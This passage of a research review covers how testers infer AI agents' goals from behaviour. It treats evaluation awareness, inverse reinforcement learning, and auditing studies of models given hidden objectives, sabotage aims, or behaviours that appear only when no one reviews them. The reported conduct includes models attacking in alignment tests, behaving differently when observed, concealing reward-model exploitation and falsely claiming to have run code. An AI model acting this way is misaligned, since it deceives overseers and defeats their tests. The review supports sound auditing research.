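| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs included reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. The newer Anthropic models reasoned this way much more often and attacked less. Because both changed together across models, the data can't show whether the newer models are better aligned or only better at recognizing the test.

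GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite difficulty. In 89% of runs, its reasoning correctly stated that the responses to its actions were fabricated, so it might attack less often if it thought it was on the real internet. Disconnecting a test from the internet protects outsiders but can make the results harder to apply to actual use.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model states that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing this, such as that the developer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers also use. They cite an OpenAI finding that a model's reasoning suggested that it thought it was in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, or about one case in 130. A model that misbehaves only when it thinks it is in a simulation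 can therefore misbehave in actual use.

### Experiments that vary the signs of testing

To distinguish better alignment from better recognition of tests, a tester has to vary the signs of testing while keeping the model and the task the same. The simplest way to vary them is to add a label to the prompt.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) did this with harmful requests and 35 open models. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response, or that the situation was real, reduced average compliance by 4.8 to 5.8 percentage points. The largest drop in a single model was 44.3 points. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30.1 points.

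The "real" and "graded" labels had similar average effects, so a tester who compared them only with each other, and not with unlabelled prompts, could wrongly conclude that labels make no difference. The scoring method also mattered. Of 140 comparisons, 21 showed a statistically significant effect when a language model judged the responses, but only one did when the experimenters searched for keywords.

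Other tasks give mixed results. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a note stating that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the influence of the models' own values on their answers, which suggests that the models had not been treating the original prompt as a test. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) reports that a general notice of evaluation, placed in the instructions for managing an agent's memory, changed the average number of avoided unauthorized actions by only 0.07 points. A notice that specifically mentioned authorization reduced unauthorized actions by a further 1.22 points. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study in which only five of 25 models changed their compliance by more than 1% when they thought someone was observing them.

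A label may also fail to change whether the model thinks it is being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that a system prompt announcing real deployment did not convince models that they were talking to real users, because the style of the prompts still suggested a test. If such a label has no effect on behaviour, the tester can't tell whether the model behaves the same way in tests and in deployment or doesn't believe the label.

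Asking the model afterwards doesn't reveal whether it recognized the test while working on the original prompt, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 identified the exercise as an alignment test 45% of the time when asked, but its reasoning raised the possibility unprompted in only 2% of runs. The first figure could be too high because the question itself can prompt the suspicion, and the second could be too low because a model need not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

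Access to the network's activations gives another, incomplete measure. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models and checkpoints, with scores above 0.7, where guessing scores 0.5. This internal difference did not reliably predict whether a model would mention the test or how strongly its outputs would change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests. They then adjusted its activations, which a black-box tester can't do, so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

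The effect of recognising a test varies so much between models and tasks that testers can't apply a standard correction. They have to measure the effect for each agent, which takes many runs when the behaviour is rare. If an agent misbehaves in 30% of runs with signs of testing and 60% without them, about 40 independent runs in each condition give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 1% and 2%, each condition needs about 2,300 runs. If they are one and two in a million, each needs about 24 million.

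## Inferring goals and beliefs from a known policy

A tester who knows an agent's whole policy in one environment can predict everything the agent does there, but not what it will do once its actions have different effects. An agent that pursues a goal will change its behaviour when the old behaviour stops serving that goal, so a tester who knew its goals and beliefs could work out the new behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give this as the reason for wanting to know an agent's actual rewards rather than any rewards that fit its behaviour.

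### The costs behind a control rule

Control engineers normally start from a performance index, a formula that adds up penalties for error and effort, and calculate the rule that minimizes it. In 1964, Kalman studied the inverse problem of finding every index for which a given rule is optimal. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, point out that this problem needs restrictions, because if any index is allowed, even an unstable controller counts as optimal. Kalman assumed a linear system with constant coefficients, a linear rule with a single control, direct measurement of every state variable, and a quadratic index, which adds up squares and products of the variables.

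Take an agent that steers a vehicle towards the centre of a lane. It observes its distance x from the centre and chooses a correction u:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

The tester has found that the agent always chooses u = −0.5x, which halves the distance at each step. Suppose it does this to minimize the sum of qx² + ru² over all future steps, where q is the weight on the state and r is the weight on the control.

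Let P be the lowest total cost the agent can achieve from x = 1. Because the costs are quadratic, the lowest total from any other x is Px². If the agent at x = 1 now chooses u and acts optimally afterwards, its total cost is

q + ru² + P(1 + u)²

This is smallest when ru + P(1 + u) = 0. The agent chooses u = −0.5, so P must equal r. Putting both values back into the total gives r = q + 0.25r + 0.25r, so q = 0.5r.

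The rule therefore fixes the ratio of state cost to control cost at 0.5, but not the costs themselves. Costs of 1 and 2 fit the rule as well as costs of 50 and 100. This ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying every cost by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is optimal.

The problem gets worse if the cost may also contain the product ux. The rule u = −1.5x overshoots the centre every time, and no positive q and r make it optimal, but the cost u² + 4ux + 4.5x² does. This cost is positive unless u and x are both zero, so it looks reasonable. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved that every linear feedback rule is optimal for some quadratic cost with such a product term. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) shows that the cost can always be positive in this way if the rule stabilizes the system. So when product terms are allowed, a tester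 learns nothing about a stable linear agent's behaviour from the claim that it minimizes a cost.

With more state variables, the rule leaves more of the cost undetermined, even without product terms between state and control. For two state variables and one control, the rule has two coefficients, but the state cost has three, one for each square and one for the product of the two variables. A deadline can supply the missing information, because an optimal agent changes its rule as the deadline approaches. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) proves that this sequence of rules determines the state cost uniquely if the control cost is known and the horizon is at least two steps longer than the number of state variables. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) gives conditions for recovering the costs in continuous time, including any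 extra cost at the deadline.

### How beliefs and goals trade off

So far, the agent has known how its corrections affect the vehicle. Now suppose it believes its control is 1.5 times as strong as it really is, so it expects x(t+1) = x(t) + 1.5u(t). The same calculation shows that this agent also follows the rule u = −0.5x if its cost ratio is 1 instead of 0.5. It cares twice as much about being off centre, but makes the same corrections because it thinks each one moves the vehicle further.

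In general, if the agent believes that its control has strength b, the observed rule implies

q/r = 0.25/(1 − 0.5b)

for any b between 0 and 2. The rule gives the tester one equation with two unknowns, a belief and a goal.

| Believed strength of control | Cost ratio that fits u = −0.5x | Rule after learning the true strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | u = −0.43x |
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | u = −0.5x |
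| 1.5 | 1 | u = −0.62x |
| 1.9 | 5 | u = −0.85x |

The difference matters because, as the last column shows, all four agents behave identically until someone tells them the true strength of their control, and then they behave differently. A tester who assumed that their beliefs were correct would expect no change.

An agent that learns from experience would soon discover such an error. The agent with a believed strength of 1.5 expects a correction to take it from 1 to 0.25, but it ends up at 0.5. A tester who knows that the agent has had time to learn can reasonably assume that b is close to 1, but that assumption comes from knowing how the agent learns, not from the rule it follows.

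### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning extends Kalman's problem to agents that collect rewards as they move between situations. The agent maximizes its total expected reward, with a reward t steps in the future multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is close to 1 for a patient agent.

An agent that always picks the best action reveals little about its rewards, because its choices don't show how much better that action is than the others. Cao and colleagues therefore study agents that also value variety in their actions. Such an agent sometimes takes every action. In the simplest case, each additional unit of value multiplies an action's odds by e, or about 2.7.

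Suppose an agent moves between two places, A and B. At every step, wherever it is, it chooses to go to B 80% of the time and to A otherwise (choosing the place where it already is means staying there). If γ = 0.5, at least two rewards explain this:

- an action reward of 1.4 each time it chooses to go to B;
- a place reward of 2.8 for every step that it begins in B.

The place reward arrives one step after the choice, so the agent counts it at half its value, which is 1.4, the same as the reward for going to B. Both rewards therefore give odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of B, although one describes an agent that likes going to B and the other an agent that likes being there.

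Cao and colleagues proved that this ambiguity is general. Choose any number v(s) for each situation s. Exactly one reward then produces the observed policy and also makes v(s) the total value of being in s:

reward(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v in the next situation)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and λ, which is 1 in the example, measures how much the agent values variety. Any v is consistent with the policy. With two places and two actions, there are four rewards to find, but the policy gives only two independent probabilities, so two numbers can be chosen freely.

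The v terms have the same form as a transformation that Ng and colleagues described in 1999, now known as reward shaping. It adds reward when the agent enters certain situations and subtracts reward when the agent leaves them. Over a whole trajectory, the discounted amounts added on entry and subtracted on leaving cancel, so the total change in reward depends only on where the agent started, and the agent has no reason to change its behaviour.

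Changing the experiment can distinguish the action reward from the place reward. If the agent becomes more patient, with γ = 0.9, it still chooses B 80% of the time under the action reward, but 93% of the time under the place reward. If γ stays at 0.5 but the road to B fails half the time and returns the agent to A, it chooses B 80% of the time under the action reward and 67% under the place reward. Cao and colleagues prove that observations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to an added constant.

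*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for this that is easier to check in practice, and extends it to three agents with the same reward. A few environments may be enough if the tester can choose them freely. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) present an algorithm that needs a number of environments growing only with the logarithm of the number of situations.

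These results require the reward to stay the same when the environment changes. If the agent gets the 1.4 for arriving in B rather than for choosing to go there, it receives less when the road fails. No change to the roads would then distinguish this arrival reward from the place reward at γ = 0.5, but a different discount factor still would.

The tester must also know how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. According to Cao and colleagues, many methods tacitly assume that the agent looks only one step ahead. In the example, that assumption would select the action reward. Joar Skalse and colleagues have since studied how much of a reward different kinds of data determine (partial identifiability), and what happens when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) cites this research as close in aim to its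 own.

A wrong model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions when the rewards change. Suppose the agent has γ = 0.9 and a place reward of 1.56 for B. It chooses B 80% of the time, because 0.9 × 1.56 is about 1.4. A tester who assumes γ = 0.5 infers a place reward of 2.8. If someone then adds a reward of 2 for every step that begins in A, the tester predicts that the agent will still usually choose B, but the agent will usually choose A.

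### Why simplicity does not separate preferences from irrationality

People also make systematic mistakes, and a tester who assumes that mistakes are random will interpret these as preferences. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what a tester can infer without assuming any particular degree of rationality.

An agent can be described as a reward combined with a "planner", which is any procedure that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. For every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner may ignore the reward completely. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help identify the reward, since every reward is still compatible with the observed behaviour under some planner.

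Some of these explanations are absurd but very simple. For the lane-keeping agent, they include the following:

| Explanation | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wants nothing | always 0 | follows u = −0.5x whatever the reward |
| It wants to do exactly what it does | 1 for u = −0.5x, otherwise 0 | takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| It hates what it does | −1 for u = −0.5x, otherwise 0 | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

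The tester can also reverse a sensible explanation, describing an agent that competently tries to stay in the lane as one that wants to leave it and always chooses the worst way to do so.

Preferring simple explanations does little to rule these out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A few extra lines of code can turn any explanation that fits into the policy by applying its planner to its reward, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The three explanations in the table need only a few lines more than that program, so they are all close to the minimum length. Reversing an explanation also adds very little code, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

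Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that explanations people would consider reasonable are much longer. A reasonable account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is and why, for example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias also differ between cultures, and even within one person over time. They present this as a conjecture because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable".

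One reply is that the shortest program for a person's policy might apply the person's true planner to their true reward. A search for simple programs would then find the true explanation before the absurd ones, which are built from the policy. This relies on an empirical assumption about how people's brains are organized. We would also still need a reason to label one part of the program "reward", since the absurd explanations can use the same program and label its parts differently.

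Another reply is that the argument would also count against Occam's razor in physics, where scientists use it successfully, because a physical theory also has a version with two reversals that cancel out. But both versions of the physical theory make the same predictions, so a physicist can use either. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* points out that people often attribute preferences to someone in order to satisfy those preferences, in which case confusing a preference with its opposite would be disastrous.

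A tester who only wants predictions can ignore the ambiguity if they know the policy in every environment. If they know it in just one, the explanations lead to different predictions for the others. For example, when the lane-keeping agent knows that its control has become twice as strong, it will still choose u = −0.5x if it wants nothing, but will switch to about u = −0.37x if it minimizes the costs found earlier, with a ratio of 0.5.

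Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that testers need "normative assumptions" about what agents tend to want and how they tend to fail. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's aims and mistakes. One such assumption is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. But assumptions that work for people may be wrong for an AI system, whose goals and mistakes may be of a different kind.

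### Predicting decisions in a changed environment

Bellot and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, avoid this problem by assuming that the tester can measure what the agent wants and that the agent is rational, meaning that it behaves as if it has a causal model of the world and chooses the decision with the best expected outcome according to that model. They also assume "grounding", which means that the model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the training environment. This excludes the lane-keeping agent that overestimates its control. The tester still doesn't know what the agent believes would happen if something else in the environment changed.

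Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Patients' blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1 here, may affect whether they recover. There are five equally common kinds of patient:

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
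| 5 | 0 | no | no |

Treatment 1 helps 60% of these patients and treatment 0 helps 40%, so the AI chooses treatment 1. Suppose it has to treat patients who also take a drug that sets their blood pressure to 1. Which treatment will it choose?

The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already 1. Treatment 1 works for all of them, and treatment 0 works for half. The training data doesn't show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment with a blood pressure of 1, so the AI could believe anything about them. If it believes that treatment 1 would fail for all of them and treatment 0 would always work, it expects overall success rates of 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. If it believes the opposite, it expects 100% and 20%.

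The AI's expected advantage for treatment 1 could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. This range includes both negative and positive values, so the tester can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two complete causal models that fit the training data exactly and lead to opposite choices.

An agent is weakly predictable in a new environment if the tester can prove that there is at least one available decision the agent won't take. It is strongly predictable if the tester can rule out all decisions but one. When there are only two decisions, as here, the definitions are equivalent.

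Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for weak predictability when the change sets a variable to a known value z. The agent may also see some context c, such as a symptom, before it decides. The tester can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

E(d)·P(c,z) / (P(c,z) + 1 − P(z)) > (E*·P(c,z) + 1 − P(z)) / (P(c,z) + 1 − P(z))

E(d) and E* are the average outcomes of d and d* in training cases with both c and z. P(z) is the share of training cases with z, and P(c,z) is the share with both. This version assumes that the decision doesn't affect these shares, which the full theorem doesn't require. The left side is the worst result the agent could expect from d, and the right side is the best it could expect from d*. Without context, both denominators are 1, and the example gives 0.4 on the left and 0.8 on the right.

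### When the bounds become informative

For the condition to hold without context, the new value z must have been common in training. If decisions don't affect the variable, z must have occurred in more than half of the cases, however good one decision is. At the success rates in the example, it must have occurred in more than two thirds. If 80% of patients had a blood pressure of 1, treatment 1 would work for at least 80% of patients, while treatment 0 could work for at most 40% + 20% = 60%, so the tester could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

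Context can weaken this result. Suppose half of those patients had a headache, and headaches made no difference to the success rates. When the AI sees a patient with a headache, it might believe that the drug causes headaches in everyone whose blood pressure it changes. These patients would then make up a third of all patients with headaches. Both sides of the inequality would equal two thirds, so the tester could no longer rule out treatment 0.

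Training in several environments makes an agent more predictable, because its model must fit all of them. An agent is less predictable when it knows that the process behind some variable will change, but not how. By Theorem 3, its preference between two decisions could then be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the training data.

Information about the new environment makes the AI's behaviour partly predictable again. Suppose the AI moves to a hospital with older patients and learns that 90% of them have a blood pressure of 1, up from 40% in training, but not why the share rose. The bounds are then −0.55 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0. They are wider than −0.4 and −0.8 because the unknown cause may also have changed which patients have a blood pressure of 1.

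### Weaker assumptions about the agent

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions one at a time. In one case, they allow the probabilities the AI predicts in training to be wrong by up to 0.1 for any event. For the original example, they estimate bounds of −0.55 and −0.88 by sampling possible beliefs at random. Random sampling can miss the worst cases, which are −0.6 and −0.9 by direct calculation.

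An agent may also fail to notice small differences between decisions. The tester can then rule out a decision only if another is better by more than the smallest difference the agent notices. In the version where 80% of patients have a blood pressure of 1, treatment 1 is guaranteed to be better by 0.2, so the prediction fails if the AI ignores differences of up to 0.25.

It matters more if the agent has learned to pursue something other than the outcome the tester measures. Suppose the AI has its own definition of recovery, which includes at least 90% of the patients who really recover. The bounds in the original example then become −0.64 and −0.82. But this assumption alone can never rule out a treatment, however common the new blood pressure was in training, because the AI might also count every patient who doesn't recover as recovered.

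The tester also needs to limit that error. If the AI counts at most 10% of failures as successes, then in the 80% version it must expect treatment 1 to succeed at least 72% of the time and treatment 0 at most 64%. The tester can again rule out treatment 0, but with a margin of 0.08 instead of 0.2.

Knowing what the AI believes about causes can help a tester much more than a large share of familiar cases. Suppose the AI believes that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. It will expect patients who take the drug to respond like those whose blood pressure was already 1. Treatment 1 worked for all of those patients and treatment 0 for half, so the AI will choose treatment 1, even though only 40% of training cases had that blood pressure. To predict this choice, the tester has to know that the AI holds this belief, which its behaviour in training doesn't show.

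The bounds have other practical limits. They assume unlimited data on the results of every decision, but an AI that always chose treatment 1 would produce no data on treatment 0. The causal models also exclude feedback, so Bellot and colleagues warn that the bounds may be unreliable where feedback matters, as it often does for agents that act over many steps. The bounds also don't use what an AI says about its intentions, because its words may not match its actions.

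### What the agent believes about fairness and harm

The same approach can show what we can infer from an agent's behaviour about how fair it believes its own decisions are. Bellot and colleagues count a decision as fair to a person if the expected outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. The "fairness gap" is the difference between these two expected outcomes under the agent's model.

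Theorem 5 shows that a tester can learn almost nothing about this gap from behaviour. If the average outcome for the person's actual group is 0.7, the agent might believe that the outcome in the other group would have been anything from 0 to 1, so the gap could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always has a width of 1 and includes zero. A tester can therefore never prove from behaviour that an agent considers its decision unfair, or even that it considers it approximately fair.

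Behaviour reveals more about perceived harm. Here a decision harms a patient who doesn't recover but would have recovered under some default decision. Let E₀ be the recovery rate under the default and E₁ the rate under the actual decision. The share of patients whom the agent believes it harms must then lie between

max(0, E₀ − E₁) and min(E₀, 1 − E₁)

These limits follow from the paper's definition of harm. The limits printed in its Theorem 6 are different and apply to the share of patients who would recover under both decisions. If both decisions always worked, the printed formula would give a harm of 1, although nobody would be harmed.

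In the original medical example, 60% of patients recover with treatment 1 and 40% with treatment 0. If treatment 1 is the default and the AI uses treatment 0 instead, a grounded AI must believe that it harms between 20% and 60% of patients. If treatment 0 is the default and the AI uses treatment 1, the range is 0% to 40%. The AI might then believe that it harms nobody, even though a fifth of patients, those of kind 3, would have recovered with treatment 0 and don't with treatment 1.

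## Experiments in recovering policies and hidden objectives

To measure how much an investigator learns from behaviour, researchers can build an agent whose policy or objective they already know. They have done this with game programs, language models playing assigned characters, and language models trained to hide a habit. The investigator's score depends on skill as well as the information in the data, so a poor score doesn't by itself show that the data lacked the answer.

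### Reconstructing game programs

RevengeBench takes its 75 hidden programs from five games. In BattleSnake, Poker and RoboCode (a tank battle), a program makes one player's moves, while in Halite and RobotRumble it controls many units at once. Language models wrote the programs for earlier tournaments. Rahmani and colleagues collected 40 varied programs for each game and chose the 15 strongest as targets. The targets are between 29 and 443 lines of code long.

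The learner is also a language model, and it works in five rounds. In each round it receives records of the target playing 20 opponents drawn from the other 39 programs, and a list of positions where its current reconstruction would have acted differently. It then revises the reconstruction. In the active version of the task, it can also write up to five opponents per round and see how the target plays against them.

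Rahmani and colleagues score a reconstruction by letting the target play further games and comparing its action in each position with the one the reconstruction would have chosen. The action distance is 0 if the two actions are the same and 1 if they are as different as possible. In BattleSnake, any wrong direction counts as 1. In poker, the size of a bet matters. For a player with 1,000 chips, raising by 90 instead of 100 gives a distance of only 0.015, while folding instead gives 1. Every learner starts from the same simple program for each game. Its result is the fraction by which it has reduced that program's distance from the target in its best round.

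On average, the twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the distance, and GPT-5 did best. Near-complete recovery was rare. GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort closed at least 99% of the distance for seven of the 75 targets, more than any other model. Strong players were about as easy to reconstruct as weaker ones. GPT-5.5's average distance fell from 0.15 to 0.08 when it used OpenAI's Codex software and high reasoning effort.

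The score covers only positions that arise when the target plays opponents from the pool, so a reconstruction can score perfectly and still lack a rule that the target would follow in positions those opponents never produce.

An imperfect reconstruction can still be useful. Rahmani and colleagues gave language models the recovered code and asked them to write programs to beat the target. These programs won more often than those written without any code, but less often than those written with the target's true code. The test used only the five best-recovered targets in each of four games, so it probably overstates the value of a typical reconstruction.

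In RoboCode, familiarity with similar programs helped more than observation. Picking five programs at random from the pool and keeping the one closest to the target gave an average distance of 0.10. Of the four models that Rahmani and colleagues compared with this baseline, only GPT-5 did better, at 0.08. The other three scored 0.16 to 0.19, although each had seen the target play 100 games. A tester who knows what kind of program the target's designers tend to write can search a much smaller model class.

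### What designing opponents added

Rahmani and colleagues ran the same four models with and without the option of writing their own opponents. The table shows the average action distance over all five games:

| Model | Watching only | Watching and writing opponents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 |

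The paper reports that probing by writing opponents helped in 16 of the 20 pairings of a model with a game. But its rounded averages show a smaller distance in only 12, no difference in three and a larger distance in five. Across all 20, the distance fell by an average of 0.013. If the pairings are treated as independent, this is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that probing helps on average.

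According to Rahmani and colleagues, probing helps models that can design a good experiment and write working code for it. GPT-5 wrote a BattleSnake opponent that avoided walls and occupied squares, because a longer game would take the target through more varied positions. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that stayed still or did nothing. Weaker models also wrote more opponents that failed to run, which used up their allowance without producing any data.

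The results only partly fit this account. DeepSeek v4 Pro gained four times as much as GPT-5, although it was the weaker model overall and many of its RoboCode opponents failed to run. GPT-5 may have had less left to learn after watching. The active learners could also see up to 25 extra games, so some of the gain may have come from more data rather than better-chosen data.

The passive learners also watched the target play many different opponents, which gave them some of the independent variation in inputs that an investigator needs when an agent acts in a closed loop. Probing would probably have shown a larger benefit if the passive learners had seen only one opponent.

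### Inferring motivations and moral outlooks

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule tested whether an observer can infer the values behind an agent's actions. They prompted the language model Llama 3.1-8B to play 36 characters in a text-based dungeon. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine "belief systems" from the game Dungeons & Dragons. Each belief system combines an attitude to rules (lawful, neutral or chaotic) with a moral stance (good, neutral or evil). These are moral outlooks, unlike the beliefs about cause and effect that made the medical AI in the previous section hard to predict.

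Starace and Soule designed the dungeon to bring out differences between the characters. For example, a heavy golden idol should attract a character who wants wealth and put off one who wants speed. Moral dilemmas similarly tested the belief systems. After filtering, the data contained 10,338 games and about 1.2 million steps. Starace and Soule trained neural networks on 70% of the games, with the correct labels attached, and tested them on games the networks had not seen.

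| What the network had to identify | Number of types | Accuracy by guessing | Best accuracy | Share of available information recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 4 | 25% | 98–100% | 97% |
| Belief system | 9 | 11.1% | 34.0% | 16.3% |

Their explanation is that a motivation shows directly in what a character collects, avoids or explores, whereas the same action can follow from several belief systems. A character may help a stranger out of compassion, because the rules require it, or to keep a balance between good and evil. Exploiting or betraying someone fits fewer belief systems. This would explain why the network recognized Chaotic Evil characters 59.4% of the time but Lawful Neutral ones only 23.2%.

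Both results depend on which language model plays the characters. When Starace and Soule applied the same networks to games played by three other models, accuracy fell to between 59% and 64% for motivations and between 11% and 22% for belief systems. The network labelled 99% of the games played by Llama 3.3-70B, a larger model from the same family as the original, as Lawful Good. Yet a judge who didn't know which model had produced each game found that all the models played their characters about equally well.

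### The 2025 auditing game and its successor

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how this model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired its objective. The model was first trained on invented documents about reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. The documents described 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, including a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences without revealing why. An auditor therefore has to discover both that the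 model adds chocolate to recipes and that it does so because it expects a reward model to score them highly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in earlier work relied crucially on access to the training data, which contained the invented documents. An auditor who finds those documents learns the objective from the model's training rather than its behaviour.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeats the game with AI agents as auditors, some of which had a new tool that translates the model's internal activations into ordinary text. It reports that auditors with this tool, but without the training data, found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the tool, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other tools for examining the model's internals.

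In a typical successful attempt, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and applied the tool to the response. The tool's text described the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. But auditors with the tool did not find significantly more of the model's odd habits. The tool mainly helped them connect a habit they had already seen with the reason for it.

Auditing is easier when the model doesn't hide what it is doing. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and two harmless models. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of conversations in parallel. The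 agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

### Black-box and internal access in 2026

AuditBench makes a broader comparison, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model flatters every user, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour by training models either on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

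The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and write its system prompt, and in most conditions it also had one further tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The table gives success rates over all 56 models:

| Tool in addition to chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | black-box | 35.5% |
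| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing many inputs | black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | black-box | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's response, with the same help | black-box | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the activations towards honesty | internal | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the three black-box techniques did no better than chat alone. Auditors often used them poorly, and they never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. An ordinary chat window doesn't offer these techniques, so a tester with only normal user access could not have achieved the higher rates.

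The benefit of internal access depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points. No tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points for the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training.

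Tests on implanted behaviours may also overstate how useful internal tools are for behaviours that arise naturally. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied unexpected behaviours that nobody had implanted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the experimenters renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

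Karvonen and colleagues asked AI predictors whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Predictors that could also use any of three tools to query the model's activations did no better than those that saw only the transcript. One likely reason is that narrow training leaves an out-of-place idea in the activations, such as reward models in a conversation about recipes, while a natural behaviour usually depends on something already in the prompt. The tools rarely showed which part of the prompt was responsible. A black-box tester can find out by making the edit and sampling new responses. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, costs about one or two dollars.

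In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) propose using internal access differently, by training the model a little and seeing how readily it picks up a suspected behaviour. They first built five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the responses. One, for example, then stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Using ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 responses to each, they could not distinguish these models from controls that lacked the hidden behaviour.

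Kane and colleagues then trained all ten models on open examples of the suspected behaviour, without the trigger, and let only 5% of the parameters change. In every pair, the model with the hidden behaviour learned to show it more strongly than its control. Training too many parameters removed the difference, and with too few, the models learned nothing. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger but has to guess the behaviour.

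The method also gave a promising result on Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the trainable parameters, this behaviour reached 64% of the level that full training produced. Angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, which an extensive search had not found in the model, stayed at zero. But safety training may also have made those two behaviours harder to teach, so this comparison is weaker than one between otherwise identical models. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

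### Comparing the experiments with the theory

The studies gave their investigators very different tasks:

| Study | Who chose the inputs | What the investigator knew in advance | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahmani and colleagues | Mostly the experimenters, partly the learner | The target is a program for a known game | Choosing similar actions in positions the target reached |
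| Starace and Soule | The designers of the dungeon | All 36 profiles, with labelled examples | Naming the right type |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | The auditor | The model has a hidden behaviour | One correct description in ten guesses |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | The auditor | The model's odd habits have a common cause | Showing that the model knows its habits exploit reward-model biases |
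| Kane and colleagues | The tester, through training examples | Which behaviour to look for | Stronger learning than in a comparison model or behaviour |

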